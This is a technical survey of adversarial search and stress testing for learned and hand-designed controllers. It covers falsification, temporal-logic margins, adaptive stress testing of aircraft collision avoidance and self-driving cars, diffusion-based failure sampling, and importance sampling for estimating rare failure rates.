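# Adversarial search for the failures of learned controllers, and what the failures show about them

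## Learned controllers and what counts as a failure

A controller is the rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. Machine learning researchers usually call it a policy. An engineer writes the rule for a cruise-control unit, whereas a learned controller gets its rule from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network until it imitates recorded demonstrations or earns a high reward in practice runs. Learned controllers operate robot arms, walking robots and cars, and play games. Because no person wrote the rule, engineers cannot simply read it to find the situations in which it fails.

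Adversarial search looks for those situations. An adversary (an optimiser, a second trained policy, a generative model or a person) tries to make the controller fail by setting the circumstances in which it has to act.

### Why an average score is a poor guide

Testers usually run a controller for many episodes, each from a random starting condition to an end, and report the share that succeed. This works for common failures but badly for rare ones. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, pointed out that being confident that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. They imagined a car company for which one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. It would have to drive at least 100 million test miles before it had good reason to release the car.

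The same researchers trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, and it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have about a 91% chance of seeing no falls. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 330,000 episodes, more than the whole of training.

A score also depends on the failure test, the rule that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) set a simulated two-armed robot 80 household tasks. The best policy they tested, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. In cluttered rooms it completed the task in 61% of episodes. The figure falls to 48% if a success must also be free of unsafe contact, which the researchers define as shifting a bystander object by more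 than 1 centimetre, turning it by more than 0.1 radian, or pressing on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. Those thresholds are judgement calls, but they improve on earlier tests that flag any contact and so treat nudging a cup by 2 millimetres the same as knocking it off the table.

### How small errors build up

A controller runs in a closed loop, where each action changes what it observes next. A driving policy that steers slightly wide must then act from slightly nearer the edge of the road, where it may have little training data. By contrast, when an image classifier mislabels a photograph, the error doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

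*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives the classic bound. A policy that errs with probability ε per step on the states its human expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs for T steps on its own. Roughly, the chance of at least one error grows to about Tε, and after the first error the policy may err on every remaining step. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per episode if errors had no after-effects, but the bound allows 10.

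The worst case is worse when actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles, as robots' actions are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation can exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This holds even for stable systems, in which the effect of any one perturbation dies away exponentially fast. In their simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy they ran. But they designed that system to be hard, and the result does not hold if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. It also does not apply to some policy designs, including those that commit to several actions at a time.

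It is less clear how much this matters on ordinary tasks. Roboticists often have a policy execute a block of actions, sometimes half a second to a second long, before it takes in new observations. The common justification was that fewer decisions leave less room for errors to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* and found that compounding errors were real but secondary. In their experiments, the blocks helped mainly because human demonstrators act on memory that the policy lacks. But when a push comes just after a block begins, the policy can't respond until the block ends.

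A failure in a closed loop develops over a sequence of events. A disturbance too small to matter by itself may cause a crash many steps later.

### The common model and its three tasks

Most work on the subject fits a scheme set out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). A system, here the controller and the machine it steers, operates in an environment. The adversary perturbs the environment through disturbances such as sensor noise, a gust or another driver's move. A disturbance trajectory **x** lists one disturbance for each time step and has a likelihood p(**x**), which testers take from expert judgement or learn from data. With the system and environment fixed, a function f (in practice a simulator) turns **x** into a state trajectory **s** = f(**x**), which records everything that happened in the episode.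 A safety property ψ states that some bad event never occurs, and **s** ∈ ψ means that the episode satisfied it.

The scheme yields three tasks. Falsification asks for any counterexample, that is, any disturbance trajectory that ends in failure:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Most-likely failure analysis asks for the counterexample with the highest likelihood:

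$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \ p(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system fails when disturbances arise at their assumed natural frequency:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the failure rate under p.

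Suppose only four disturbance trajectories existed, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and the last two led to failure. Finding either of those two would complete the falsification task. The most likely failure is the third trajectory, and the failure probability is 0.01. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the failure probability can accomplish all three tasks, because the estimator has to find failures and can then pick the most likely one. Completing the falsification task need not accomplish the other two. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsifiers tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

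### Turning a failure test into a number

If a yes-or-no failure test labels all 10,000 episodes "safe", the results don't show which came closest to failing, so they can't guide the adversary's search. A margin can guide it, because it measures how far each episode stayed from failure and turns negative once the episode has failed.

Signal temporal logic supplies such a number for a large class of rules. It is a formal language for statements about quantities over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Corso and colleagues use it to state an aircraft rule: two planes must never be closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. With d_h and d_v for the two separations, the formula is

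$$\Box\, \neg\,(d_h < 500 \ \wedge\ d_v < 100)$$

where □ means "always", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". In 2010 Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave a recipe, building on earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas, for converting a formula like this into a number piece by piece. Each inequality becomes a difference, so "d_h < 500" becomes 500 − d_h. "And" becomes the smaller of two values, "not" flips the sign, and "always" becomes the smallest value over time. Flipping the sign of a minimum gives a maximum. The margin at one moment is therefore the larger of (d_h − 500) and (d_v − 100), and the episode's margin is the smallest of these over time.

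| Moment | Horizontal, vertical (feet) | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800, 60 | 300 | −40 | 300 |
| 2 | 450, 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 450, 80 | −50 | −20 | −20 |

The larger of the two differences is the right one to use because one adequate separation is enough to keep the planes safe. At the second moment they are too close horizontally, but the 130 feet of height between them still keeps them safe. At the third moment both separations are too small, and the episode as a whole scores −20.

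The margin also tells us how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If the episode had stopped after the second moment, its margin would be 30, and no error of less than 30 feet in the recorded separations could change the verdict. However, Donzé and Maler show that a signal that barely meets a deadline can have the same margin as one that meets it comfortably, and they define a separate measure of timing.

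The whole score depends on one moment and one condition, here the third moment and the vertical separation. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (2018) uses this by pushing the trajectory towards violation at that moment. Relying on one condition is a weakness when the quantities differ in scale. At the first moment, the vertical separation could be anything from 0 to 400 feet and the margin would still be 300, so the search gets no guidance about height until the planes have closed in horizontally.

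Dividing each difference by its own threshold gives margins of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. The verdicts are the same, but the horizontal separation now determines the last value instead of the vertical one, so a search would target a different quantity. Corso and colleagues add that rescaling properly requires the range of each variable, which testers may not know in advance.

### The search loop

Given a margin, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. The adversary proposes a disturbance trajectory, the simulator runs the episode, and the failure test returns a margin, which the adversary uses to choose its next proposal. The loop stops at the first negative margin or when the budget runs out. To look for the most likely failure, a tester can instead minimise an objective that equals the margin for safe episodes and −p(**x**) for failed ones, so that the search continues towards likelier failures.

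Corso and colleagues sort the algorithms into four families.

- Black-box optimisers, such as simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and Bayesian optimisation, treat the whole disturbance trajectory as one point and look for the point with the lowest cost.
- Path planners build the trajectory step by step and steer the environment towards states that earlier runs did not reach.
- Reinforcement learning trains the adversary as a policy in its own right, one that picks each disturbance from the current state; adaptive stress testing often takes this form.
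- Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweights the results to recover the true failure rate.

The first family requires the least from the simulator but is hurt the most by long episodes, because the number of possible trajectories grows so quickly. With only two possible disturbances at each step, a 50-step episode already has about 10¹⁵ possible trajectories.

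All four can treat the controller as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs. White-box methods use the controller's internals, such as the network's weights, and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Such proofs are feasible for small networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large, which is the main reason black-box search is so common. However, a black-box search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. A Stanford AI Lab article on these methods lists among its open problems how sure we can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

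Engineers developed most of these methods for controllers designed by hand. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) cites 2004 work on monitoring continuous signals and a 2012 method for falsifying hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, as an automatic gearbox does. Researchers applied the approach to aircraft collision avoidance in 2015. By 2018 they were also using it on driving policies and, in the work of Uesato and colleagues, on agents trained by reinforcement learning. The mathematics carried over almost unchanged, but there was no longer a design document to compare the failures with.

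### Two disputed matters

That absence gives rise to the first dispute, which is whether failures explain a controller. The Stanford article takes the optimistic view that engineers can use failure examples to understand a system's flaws and fix them in the next version. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* is more guarded. It says that sampling methods provide example failures without a high-level description of them, and proposes generating such descriptions as temporal-logic formulas. A list of crashes doesn't show which feature of each episode mattered or whether a slightly different episode would have ended the same way. The examples are also a skewed sample, because a search that minimises a margin or maximises a likelihood returns extremes.

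The second dispute concerns which failures a search can reach. An adversary can choose only from its disturbance space, the set of disturbances that testers allow. The adversary of Uesato and colleagues could set only the humanoid's starting posture, so it could not find a fall that required a push, however good its optimiser. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an omission can hide. It kept the tasks of a standard robot benchmark and changed only the hardware setup, such as the camera's position or how strongly the arm executes a command. Average success across eight policies fell from 93% to 77% at the middle severity and 51% at the highest. One policy, X-VLA, would have seemed robust in a test that varied only the camera-to-arm calibration, where it succeeded 97% of the time, but it succeeded only 30% of the time when the camera had moved.

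The obvious answer is to widen the disturbance space, but this is hard to do. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes a reinforcement-learning adversary for a factory robot that moves objects onto a conveyor belt, but acknowledges that it is unclear where the adversary would get new objects. A reader who had worked on the problem replied that a generative model trained on existing data can produce arbitrary shapes. The adversary would then be limited by what the model has learned to generate rather than by the engineer's list of objects. The same reader doubted that the hardest cases are the most valuable, and suggested that for something like autonomous driving, better coverage of rare cases might be more useful.

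## Simulation: finding the likeliest path to failure

An adversary with enough freedom can almost always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line too late for any driver to react, but engineers learn little from a search that finds that crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the failure that is most likely under a model of the disturbances. The method dates from 2015 and uses reinforcement learning for the search.

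### The search as a decision problem

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. A decision-maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Here the decision-maker is the adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the controller under test is part of the environment.

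At each step the adversary observes the simulator's state s and chooses a disturbance x. The simulator applies x, runs the controller for one step and returns three things: the likelihood of x, whether a failure has occurred, and a miss distance d that measures how close the episode came to failure. The adversary's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

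where R_E is a constant of zero or more. The likelihood of a whole path is the product of the likelihoods of its disturbances. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so the reward uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum without changing which path ranks highest. The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure. After that the severity of the crash is irrelevant, and the adversary can improve its score only by finding a likelier one.

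Suppose a drone has to hover for ten steps, with a gust at each step drawn independently from a normal distribution. A gust of z standard deviations has log-likelihood −z²/2 plus a constant, which we can drop because every ten-step episode contains it ten times. Suppose also that two paths crash the drone on the last step. One has a single gust of 4 standard deviations and is otherwise calm, which scores −8. The other has four gusts of 1.5, which score −1.125 each and −4.5 in total. The difference is 3.5, so the second path is e^3.5, or about 33, times more likely. Its gusts add up to a stronger push, but log-likelihood falls with the square of each gust's size, so one extreme gust lowers it more than several moderate ones.

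The example also shows why the penalty for ending without failure has to be large. Without it, a perfectly calm episode would score 0, better than either crash. If the penalty were less than 4.5, the adversary would do best by leaving the drone alone. Later studies set the penalty at 10,000 or more, plus an amount that grows with the miss distance.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied them as compiled software that hid its internal state. The adversary could not observe the full state or set disturbances directly, so it chose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. A given seed always produces the same random draw, so replaying a list of seeds returns the simulator to the same state.

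To choose the seeds they used Monte Carlo tree search. The algorithm grows a tree from the starting condition, with a branch for each seed it has tried. At each node it follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where Q is the average score of episodes that took the branch, N counts visits to the node, n counts tries of the branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. On leaving the tree, it adds a node, finishes the episode with random seeds and updates the averages. Because there are so many possible seeds, the algorithm also limits the number of branches at a node. With the study's settings the limit is 0.5N^0.85, or about 25 branches after 100 visits, so the search returns to promising branches instead of always trying new ones.

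The researchers drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data, choosing starting conditions likely to bring the planes close together. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and pilots who obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The adversary controlled all other aspects of how the pilots flew. An encounter counted as a failure if the planes came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

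The search found a failure in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters were dangerous from the start and an adversary was steering them. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. In several, the planes crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued an instruction but before the pilot responded, so a plane told to climb started from below the other. Some failures required a pilot to fly hard against an instruction before obeying it, or to accelerate suddenly towards the other plane. Such a search always ranks failures by their likelihood under the testers' model, and the researchers judged the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied,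 because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that pilots receive before any instruction.

The three-aircraft search found a design problem. The planes coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction about their climb rate and closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. The search found it without access to the design, but people who knew the design had to explain what had gone wrong.

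### Failures that another system avoids

Engineers replacing one system with another also want to know what the new one does worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators in parallel, one with the new system and one with the old. Both get the same seeds, so the disturbances match until the two systems act differently. The adversary's reward rises by R_E if the new system fails and falls by R_E if the old one does. The reward also increases the closer the new system comes to failure, the further the old one stays from it, and the more likely both paths are.

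Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 were failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and they came from 10 encounters. A search with the roles reversed found 39 failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 encounters. These counts aren't failure rates, but ACAS X also did better in large random simulations, where it cut the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

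The failures showed where each system was weaker. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots unnecessary alarms but can leave too little time when a plane is climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed an instruction just as the planes crossed in altitude, so the pilots' delayed responses brought the planes back toward each other. A list of ACAS X failures alone would not have shown that the late alerts were a drawback of the new design.

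### A pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary set each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Besides tree search, they tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the state and outputs a normal distribution from which the simulator draws the disturbance. Training can shift that distribution gradually, but tree search over seeds can't adjust disturbances gradually because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated draws.

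| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Deep RL: simulator steps | Deep RL: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, close to the road | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 2 metres further back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The comparison, which strongly favors deep reinforcement learning, is not quite fair because each tree-search figure is the average number of steps one run took to find a collision, multiplied by 100 to represent the runs needed for confidence. In the second scenario, a single run needed about 18,500 steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning.

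Instead of the log-likelihood, the study used −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In the drone example, the single large gust would get a penalty of 1.6 and the four moderate ones a total of 3.7, so the search would favor the single gust even though it is 33 times less likely. The formula also penalizes faint noise too heavily. A hundred steps with noise of 0.1 standard deviations would get a penalty of 9.5, when the correct penalty is 0.5. Tree search struggled to bring its sensor noise down to zero, so some of its deficit against deep reinforcement learning comes from the scoring. Deep reinforcement learning still led in all three scenarios when the researchers recomputed the tree-search scores without noise, but by less.

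In a follow-up, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a single adversary for a range of starting conditions. They gave it a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, so it no longer needed to see the simulator's state. They split each of five starting quantities, such as the car's speed, into two ranges, which made 32 combinations. Tree search found collisions from the midpoints of 21 combinations, and the earlier deep-learning adversary from 29. The new adversary found collisions from only 25 midpoints, but when it could start anywhere within each combination, it found them in all 32. Its highest-scoring collision did not start from a midpoint, so a search confined to that coarse grid would have missed it.

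The car ran a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for following traffic, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. When the pedestrian started further back, the car noticed too late to avoid a crash, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues suggested that it should also watch the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian for the crashes in the other two scenarios. They could easily trace the car's fault to a line of the rule because they had written the rule and knew it was unsafe.

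Most of the systems in this early work were designed by hand. ACAS X is a partial exception, since its designers computed its instructions by optimisation against a model of aircraft encounters, but it did not learn from training runs. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives an example with a learned controller, a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart while the adversary nudges the cart. Researchers later stress-tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images.

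### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identified two weaknesses of the method. It tends to return crashes that the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle, and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Both weaknesses arise because the reward doesn't depend on who is at fault or on how much the crashes differ from one another.

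To judge when the car was to blame, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules. The rules set a minimum safe distance based on speeds, reaction times and braking limits, and specify how each party must respond once the gap is too small. A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the episode. Under the original reward, the car was blameless in most of the collisions found. Under the new reward, it was partly at fault in every collision, and in most it behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the episode. In one, sensor noise led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

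To find a variety of failures, they added a reward for paths that differed from the failures already found. They tested it with two cars and two pedestrians, and asked for 25 failures each time.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

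Ten of the 25 failures now exposed possible faults in the driving policy, compared with none before. The other 15 were the same kind as before, and the researchers had not yet combined the two rewards. Both changes also give up some of the original aim. An adversary rewarded for variety no longer searches only for the most likely failure, and one restricted to blameworthy crashes depends on the testers' definition of blame.

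Engineers still use and extend the method. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use one recurrent adversary to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. The adversary's reward discourages abrupt changes of course, which keeps the attacking ships' movements plausible. They found that they could also make the trained adversary effective against a different version of the avoidance system.

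### From one failure to the whole distribution

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of each other failure. It does not limit their combined probability. A thousand other failure paths, each a tenth as likely as the top one, are together a hundred times as likely as it is. An engineer who fixes only the most likely failure may barely change how often the system fails.

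Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead try to generate failures in proportion to how often they would occur:

$$p^{*}(\mathbf{x}) \propto \mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x} \text{ leads to failure}\}\; p(\mathbf{x})$$

The researchers use a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small corrections, as image generators do. Such a model normally needs examples to learn from, and failures are rare, so they start with ordinary disturbances. The model generates 10,000 trajectories, the simulator computes the margin of each, and the model trains on those with the lowest margins, including any from earlier rounds. The desired margin is an input to the model, so the researchers can set it lower in the next round. They repeat the process until the margin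 threshold reaches failure.

To find out what the true failures looked like, they ran plain random simulations, which for a simulated lunar lander took 2 billion episodes, or 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by. On the lander, the diffusion model scored 0.88 and adaptive stress testing 0.03, with the same number of simulations. On an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, the scores were 0.98 and 0.002. Adaptive stress testing produced failures more reliably on the lander, in 91% of its episodes against the diffusion model's 67%, but its failures were nearly all alike.

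Missed failure modes partly explain this on the lander, which can drift off to either side, but the researchers identified only one group of disturbances behind the F-16 failures. Dimension probably matters too, since an F-16 episode contains 1,200 noise values. In a typical episode their squares, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 1,200, which gives a log-likelihood near −600 on the scale of the drone example. The likeliest single path to failure keeps almost all of these values close to zero. It therefore looks unlike the failures that would occur in practice, because real sensor noise is never that low.

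*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to any starting traffic state. Its diffusion model generates sensor noise that makes a rule-based car collide at a crossroads. When the other car came from the south, the same road as the car under test, random simulation produced 1,028 collisions in 707 million episodes, while the diffusion model produced collisions in 21% of its samples. The gain was much smaller elsewhere. For cars from the north, only 0.5% of samples ended in a collision, about six times the random rate, and for cars from the west, the model covered just 43% of the true failures. Measuring coverage also requires the huge random simulation that the method is supposed to make unnecessary, so testers could not check it this way on a system with much rarer failures.

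More recent work links these generators to failure probabilities. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) treats guidance towards failure as a form of importance sampling, in which a predicted margin determines how much more often the model generates each episode. It proves that this raises the share of failures as long as the predictions rank episodes reasonably well. Reweighting the episodes could, in principle, give a failure rate.

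### Using failures as training data

Delecki and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested hand-designed controllers. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to steer a ship to a goal and searched for its failures during training. In each round, an optimiser takes 16 new encounters with another ship and tries up to 320 courses for that ship in each, looking for one that makes the current policy break the rules of navigation at sea. The resulting scenarios replace the oldest in a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on random draws from the pool.

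The other ship must obey the rules too, so the optimiser can't cause a failure by making it ram the controlled ship. A rule such as "give way when another ship is crossing" holds trivially if no ship ever crosses, and the failure test's ordinary margin doesn't distinguish that case from real compliance. The search therefore first creates an encounter, then tries to provoke a violation.

They compared policies trained this way, using three different optimisers, with one trained on random encounters.

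| Measure | Random training | Training on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance in random encounters | 78% | 89–90% |
| Rule compliance in adversarial encounters | 36% | 72–73% |
| Reached the goal, random scenarios | 75% | 44–47% |

The compliance figures leave out episodes in which no rule applied. The adversarial test scenarios came from the same pools that the search had built for training the second group, so the result on random encounters is more convincing. The second group had no such advantage there and still broke the rules about half as often. But its policies made wider evasive turns and reached the goal far less often, and more than a quarter of the adversarial encounters still ended in a violation.

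Training on these failures didn't require anyone to work out why the ship broke a rule, because the algorithm needed only the scenario and a penalty. The researchers suggest adding a safeguard that overrides the policy when its action would break the rules.

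## Simulation: finding starting conditions that cause rare failures

Suppose a controller completes n random episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the record still leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

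The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The car company described earlier could tolerate one at-fault crash per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without such a crash, it could be confident only that the rate is below three times that limit. To be confident that the rate is below the limit itself, it would need 300 million crash-free miles, and one crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 million. Strictly speaking, every change to the controller restarts the count, because the earlier miles tested a different controller.

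### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues cut this cost by skipping situations that the controller would almost certainly handle. Their adversary chooses only the starting condition x, which is the shape of the track for a simulated racing car and the initial pose for the humanoid. Chance settles the rest. They define a failure predictor as the function that gives the probability of failure from each start:

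$$f_*(x) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{start } x)$$

A tester who knew this function could find a failure fastest by running the controller repeatedly from the starting condition with the highest value. In practice, a neural network has to learn an approximation, f, which requires examples of failure. The fully trained humanoid falls so rarely that collecting 100 falls would take 11 million episodes, nearly 40 times as many as training took.

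The researchers instead got their examples from the training log, which recorded the start and outcome of every episode. Earlier versions of the humanoid fell more often. They discarded the beginning of training, when the controller failed very often, and used the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car. For each episode, the network also received as input how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the controller's actions.

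Their reasoning is easiest to follow if the failure probability is the product of two factors, g(x) for the difficulty of the start and h for the weakness of the version. A version that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples of failure for learning g. The network may still get h badly wrong for the final controller, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same constant, so it doesn't change the ranking of the starts or affect the search.

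To search, the algorithm draws a pool of random starts (10,000 poses or 1,000 tracks), picks the one with the highest predicted failure probability and runs one episode from it. If the controller succeeds, the algorithm draws a new pool, so it doesn't keep retrying a start whose failure probability the network overestimates. All the starts come from the distribution used for ordinary random testing, so the search can't produce a failure by using an impossible pose.

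| Median episodes to a first failure | Random starts | Starts that caused failures in training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | not usable | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five controllers in each task. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including training the predictor. Replaying old failures is simpler and also beat random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid controllers, which had learned to handle every start it had once failed from. Increasing the pool tenfold reduced the humanoid median further, from 33 episodes to 11, which suggests that the starts at the very top of the ranking were the most dangerous.

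### From one failure to a failure rate

The 33 episodes show that the humanoid can fall but not how often it does, because the search chose the starts for their danger. Importance sampling corrects for such a choice, and engineers also use it to accelerate the testing of road vehicles. If starts occur naturally with density p(x) and the tester draws them with density q(x), the estimated failure rate after n episodes is

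$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 otherwise. A failure from a start that the tester drew 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth of a failure.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when q is proportional to p times the square root of the true failure probability. Relative to their natural frequencies, a start from which the controller fails 1% of the time is then sampled a tenth as often as one from which it always fails. If q were proportional to p times the failure probability itself, that start would be sampled only a hundredth as often, and the occasional failure from it would carry a large weight and make the estimate vary more. To sample from q, the algorithm draws a start from p and keeps it with probability √f(x).

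They counted an estimate as good if it came within a factor of three of the true rate, and measured how many episodes each method needed to produce a good estimate 95% of the time. The predictor reduced the number from 11,000 to 750 for the car (14-fold) and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid (34-fold). These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure. A search can stop at any failure, but an estimate requires samples from all the important kinds of failure.

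Better estimates also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved at different points in training. In a random test that used more episodes than training had, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have given them. The failure rate also didn't fall steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor way to choose.

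### What the sampler never draws

The correction works only if the sampler can draw every starting condition from which the controller may fail. This requirement, called the support condition, is that q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0 and f\*(x) > 0.

Suppose a controller always fails when it starts in either of two separate regions, and never fails elsewhere. Region A has a natural probability of 0.00001 and region B of 0.0001, so the true failure rate is 0.00011. The tester knows about A and draws half of all starts from it, but never draws from B. Each failure in A gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 episodes about 500 fail, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001. This is the correct failure rate for region A alone, but the controller's true failure rate is 11 times higher.

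The tester would see no sign of a problem in the data. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate, so the result looks precise, and more episodes would make it look even more precise.

Giving the sampler a tiny chance of drawing from B satisfies the condition but hardly helps. Suppose it draws from B once in a million episodes, and each run has 1,000 episodes. Then 999 of every 1,000 runs will miss B and give an estimate of about 0.00001. In the remaining run, a single failure from B gets a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100, which raises the estimate to 0.1, about 900 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all runs is correct, but no single run gives a usable answer. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves more generally that when a sampler concentrates on one failure region and neglects another, the measured error can look small while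 the estimate settles well below the true rate.

This weakens one argument that Uesato and colleagues made for their own sampler. They reasoned that it must have covered all the failures, because the variance would have been very large if it had badly undersampled any of them. But the variance looks very large only in the rare runs that reach the neglected region. Their better evidence was a comparison with the true failure rates, which they measured with 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. The sampler's estimates agreed with those rates to within a factor of three. But a sampler could miss more than half of the total risk and still agree that closely, and a tester who could run 20 million random episodes would have little need for the sampler.

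A common safeguard is to draw some of the starts by ordinary random sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a "defensive mixture", in which a share α of the starts comes from the guided sampler and the rest from the natural distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so with an even split the largest possible weight is 2, and a surprise failure can't badly distort the estimate. The tester still has to sample region B, though, and with an even split it takes about 60,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of doing so at least once. For failures that the predictor gives no information about, the 3/n bound applies again, and only the natural draws count towards n.

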